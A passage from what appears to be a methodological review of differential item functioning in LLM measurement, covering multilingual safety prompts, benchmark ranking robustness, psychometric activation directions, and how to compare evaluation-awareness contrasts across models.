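| 25% | 0.009 | 0.081 | 0.088 |
| 40% | 0.024 | 0.338 | 0.173 |
| 50% | 0.042 | 0.604 | 0.270 |

Drawing prompts at random would give the percentage in the left-hand column. When the planted effects were balanced, the selection was nearly perfect even with DIF in half of the prompts, but when they all pointed the same way, it was worse than random at that level. The responses look the same whether a language makes half the prompts harder or the other half easier.

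The last column is less informative than it looks because the researchers took the size and direction of its effects from their own estimates, which depend on the anchors they were trying to validate. They acknowledge this and treat the result as a self-consistency check.

They also repeated the analysis with each of the other nine languages as the reference in place of English. The ranking of models was fairly stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.88. The list of the 100 prompts with the highest DIF changed more, with two references typically sharing about 55 prompts. English was the least safe language for 19 to 22 of the 61 configurations under every reference. Conclusions about broad patterns therefore depended less on the choice of reference than conclusions about which prompts were at fault.

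### Near-tied benchmark rankings

In the other study, *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) examined whether DIF affects rankings in practice. They analysed item-level answers from thousands of models on five benchmarks, using five model families, including Qwen, Llama and Gemma, as the DIF groups.

To avoid circularity, they split the people and organisations who uploaded the models into two halves. They used the models from one half to find items with low DIF, scored the models from the other half on those items, and then swapped the halves. To estimate DIF, they first adjusted for several dimensions of ability without using the family labels, then gave each item an effect for every family, constrained to sum to zero across families. After three rounds of purification, they kept the half of the items with the least DIF in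 each group of similar topic and difficulty, and re-weighted the remaining items so that each group counted as much as before.

The overall rankings hardly changed, with rank correlations of 0.900 to 0.948. But many pairs of models from different families that had been within one percentage point of each other swapped places. Any subset of half the items would reverse some close pairs, so Zheng and Yang compared the result with 1,000 random subsets matched for size, topic and difficulty:

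| Benchmark | Close pairs reversed, low-DIF items | Close pairs reversed, random items |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 33.8% | 34.7% |

Close pairs within the same family also reversed more often with low-DIF items than with random items, by about 10 percentage points on the four affected benchmarks. DIF between families can't directly explain this increase, so selecting low-DIF items must also change the benchmark in some other way. The increase was 6.7 to 18.0 points larger for pairs from different families.

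The items' family effects correlated between the two halves at 0.31 to 0.59, so the DIF was not just noise. However, no family gained consistently across the benchmarks, and no theme explained the DIF when two language models labelled the items' content without seeing the results. Zheng and Yang conclude that a lead of less than one point needs evidence that it would hold with a different mix of items. They do not claim that the low-DIF ranking is correct.

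They call their low-DIF items anchors, but those items are a scoring subset and do not link scales. The design is still worth borrowing for contrastive scores. A researcher could drop the contrasts that behave most differently between models and check whether the ranking changes more than it does after dropping the same number at random. Without the random comparison, a change in ranking would be hard to interpret.

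### Sixteen psychological directions

*Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* is the closest case that uses activations. It compares each model's pattern of directions with a human pattern instead of putting the models' scores on one scale.

The human data come from 272 Taiwanese students who answered seven questionnaires, which give 16 subscales such as loneliness, life satisfaction and extraversion. The researchers calculated the correlation between each of the 120 pairs of subscales. They then built a direction for each subscale in each of 14 models. Each prompt described a person through answers to all 114 questionnaire items. Answers on the target subscale were at their maximum in the target condition and their minimum in the reference condition, while the other answers were random. The model replied to 20 open-ended questions as that person, and the researchers averaged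 the activations over its replies. They used ten random sets of the other answers, which gave 200 replies per condition.

The cosines between pairs of the 16 directions also give 120 values, so the researchers could correlate the two sets. The correlation was 0.66 in Qwen 2.5 14B Instruct, 0.42 in the 7B version and 0.37 in Llama 3 8B Instruct. In the seven base models, which have had no instruction tuning, it was at most 0.14.

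The comparison needs no common axes, because cosines depend only on angles within one model. It also needs no common zero point for the scores and no common unit, since multiplying all the activations by a constant leaves every cosine unchanged. However, a layer must still be chosen, and the researchers picked the best-matching layer for each model, which favours high correlations. When the layer was fixed at 60% of the model's depth, the correlation fell from 0.66 to 0.51 in the 14B model and from 0.42 to 0.29 in the 7B model, though the average change across all 14 models was only 0.035.

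Low values are hard to interpret in the smaller models, where the directions were unreliable. If two directions have reliabilities $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$, noise shrinks the cosine between them by a factor of about $\sqrt{\rho_1\rho_2}$. With both reliabilities at 0.3, a true cosine of 0.5 would appear as 0.15, which could easily be indistinguishable from random error. A smaller model might therefore represent the traits much as people do and still show no match. In one steering test, only 9 of the 16 directions reached a reliability of 0.3.

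High values could also reflect a single broad distinction between pleasant and unpleasant traits. People who score high on one pleasant trait tend to score high on others, so this distinction could produce much of the human pattern, and a model that represents nothing else might match that pattern quite well. The researchers ruled out similar item wording as the main cause, because controlling for it barely changed the correlations, but that control does not address pleasantness. Removing the largest component from both patterns and comparing what remains would test this explanation more directly.

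The researchers used double centring only in their steering tests, where they added each direction to the activations and measured how the answers on every subscale changed. Double centring helps to isolate the effect of a particular direction on a particular subscale, because some directions shift all the answers and answers on some subscales shift under any direction. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, the centred results correlated with the human pattern at 0.28 for directions fitted by regression. For contrastive directions, the correlation was 0.14 and not statistically significant. They did not double-centre the cosines. Adding a constant to every cosine doesn't change their correlation with the human values, but a few directions that tend to resemble all the others can still distort it.

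### What carries over to activations

The median rule, the lasso, alignment and robust scaling all work best when most contrasts behave alike and a few stand out. Noël's results suggest that framing pairs often don't follow this pattern. For the three pairs that share the supervised-trial framing, Qwen2.5-7B's score minus Qwen2.5-0.5B's is +0.047, −0.028 and −0.054, with no clear cluster. The mean difference is −0.012 and the median is −0.028, but if a single pair is used as the anchor, which model scores higher depends on the pair chosen. Across all 36 pairs, the small models outscored the large ones in exactly half, so a majority rule can't determine which group scores higher.

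In this situation the median may even be worse than the mean. If the contrasts' effects are normally distributed around the true difference, the median needs about 57% more contrasts than the mean to be as precise. The median is better for a different problem, when there are a few extreme outliers.

The small number of models is another obstacle, because alignment estimates the typical pattern from many groups. Noël's main analysis has four models, and the 14 models in the psychological study come from only two families. Scoring more texts makes each gap $D_j$ more precise but doesn't help decide which gaps are sound.

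Layer 20 of one model has no definite counterpart in another, whereas a translated questionnaire item is still recognisably the same question. If the researcher picks each model's best layer separately for each contrast, part of the gap between two models reflects those choices, and the usual methods would count that part as DIF. Fixing a relative depth in advance makes the procedure consistent, but doesn't guarantee that the layers serve the same function.

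A more basic problem is that one direction may mix several dimensions. In the example, suppose model B exceeds model A by 0.10 in how strongly it represents being evaluated and by 1.0 in how strongly it represents exam formatting. If contrasts 4 and 5 pick up formatting with weights of 0.50 and 0.65, they will show gaps of exactly 0.60 and 0.75. Both would work consistently in the two models and look like outliers only because the analysis assumes a single dimension. If most of the contrasts had picked up formatting, the median rule would have treated the purer ones as faulty.

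A better design can reduce this problem before any statistical correction. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* presents evaluation and deployment prompts in both benchmark and casual formats. A researcher can then build one contrast within each format and check whether the models differ by the same amount in both.

Averaging over many independently written contrasts assumes less than the majority rules do, because no contrast has to be free of DIF. The researcher defines the population of contrasts that count as measures of the concept, then treats the ones in the study as a sample from it. The mean gap estimates the average difference over that population. The result still depends on how the researcher defines the population, and with interactions as large as Noël's, a precise estimate requires a great many contrasts.

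The range of the gaps is also informative because, with equal loadings, every rule in this section for choosing $\Delta$ gives a value between the smallest gap and the largest. In the example that range is 0.10 to 0.75, so model B is ahead under every rule, although the size of its lead is very uncertain. For the three framing pairs above, the range includes zero, so the order of the models is undetermined. Wallin and Huang likewise recommend reporting how the results change under different plausible assumptions. But the range does not show errors that all the contrasts share, such as a control corpus that one model represents as more test-like than the other does. Wallin and Huang list DIF that is widespread or mostly in one direction as an unsolved problem for every method that works without known anchors.

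Comparing patterns does not even require a common zero point. A researcher can check whether two models rank the same texts in the same order, or whether, in both models, the directions for audits and leaderboards are more similar than those for audits and private chats. This would show whether the models organise the concept similarly, but not which one represents it more strongly.
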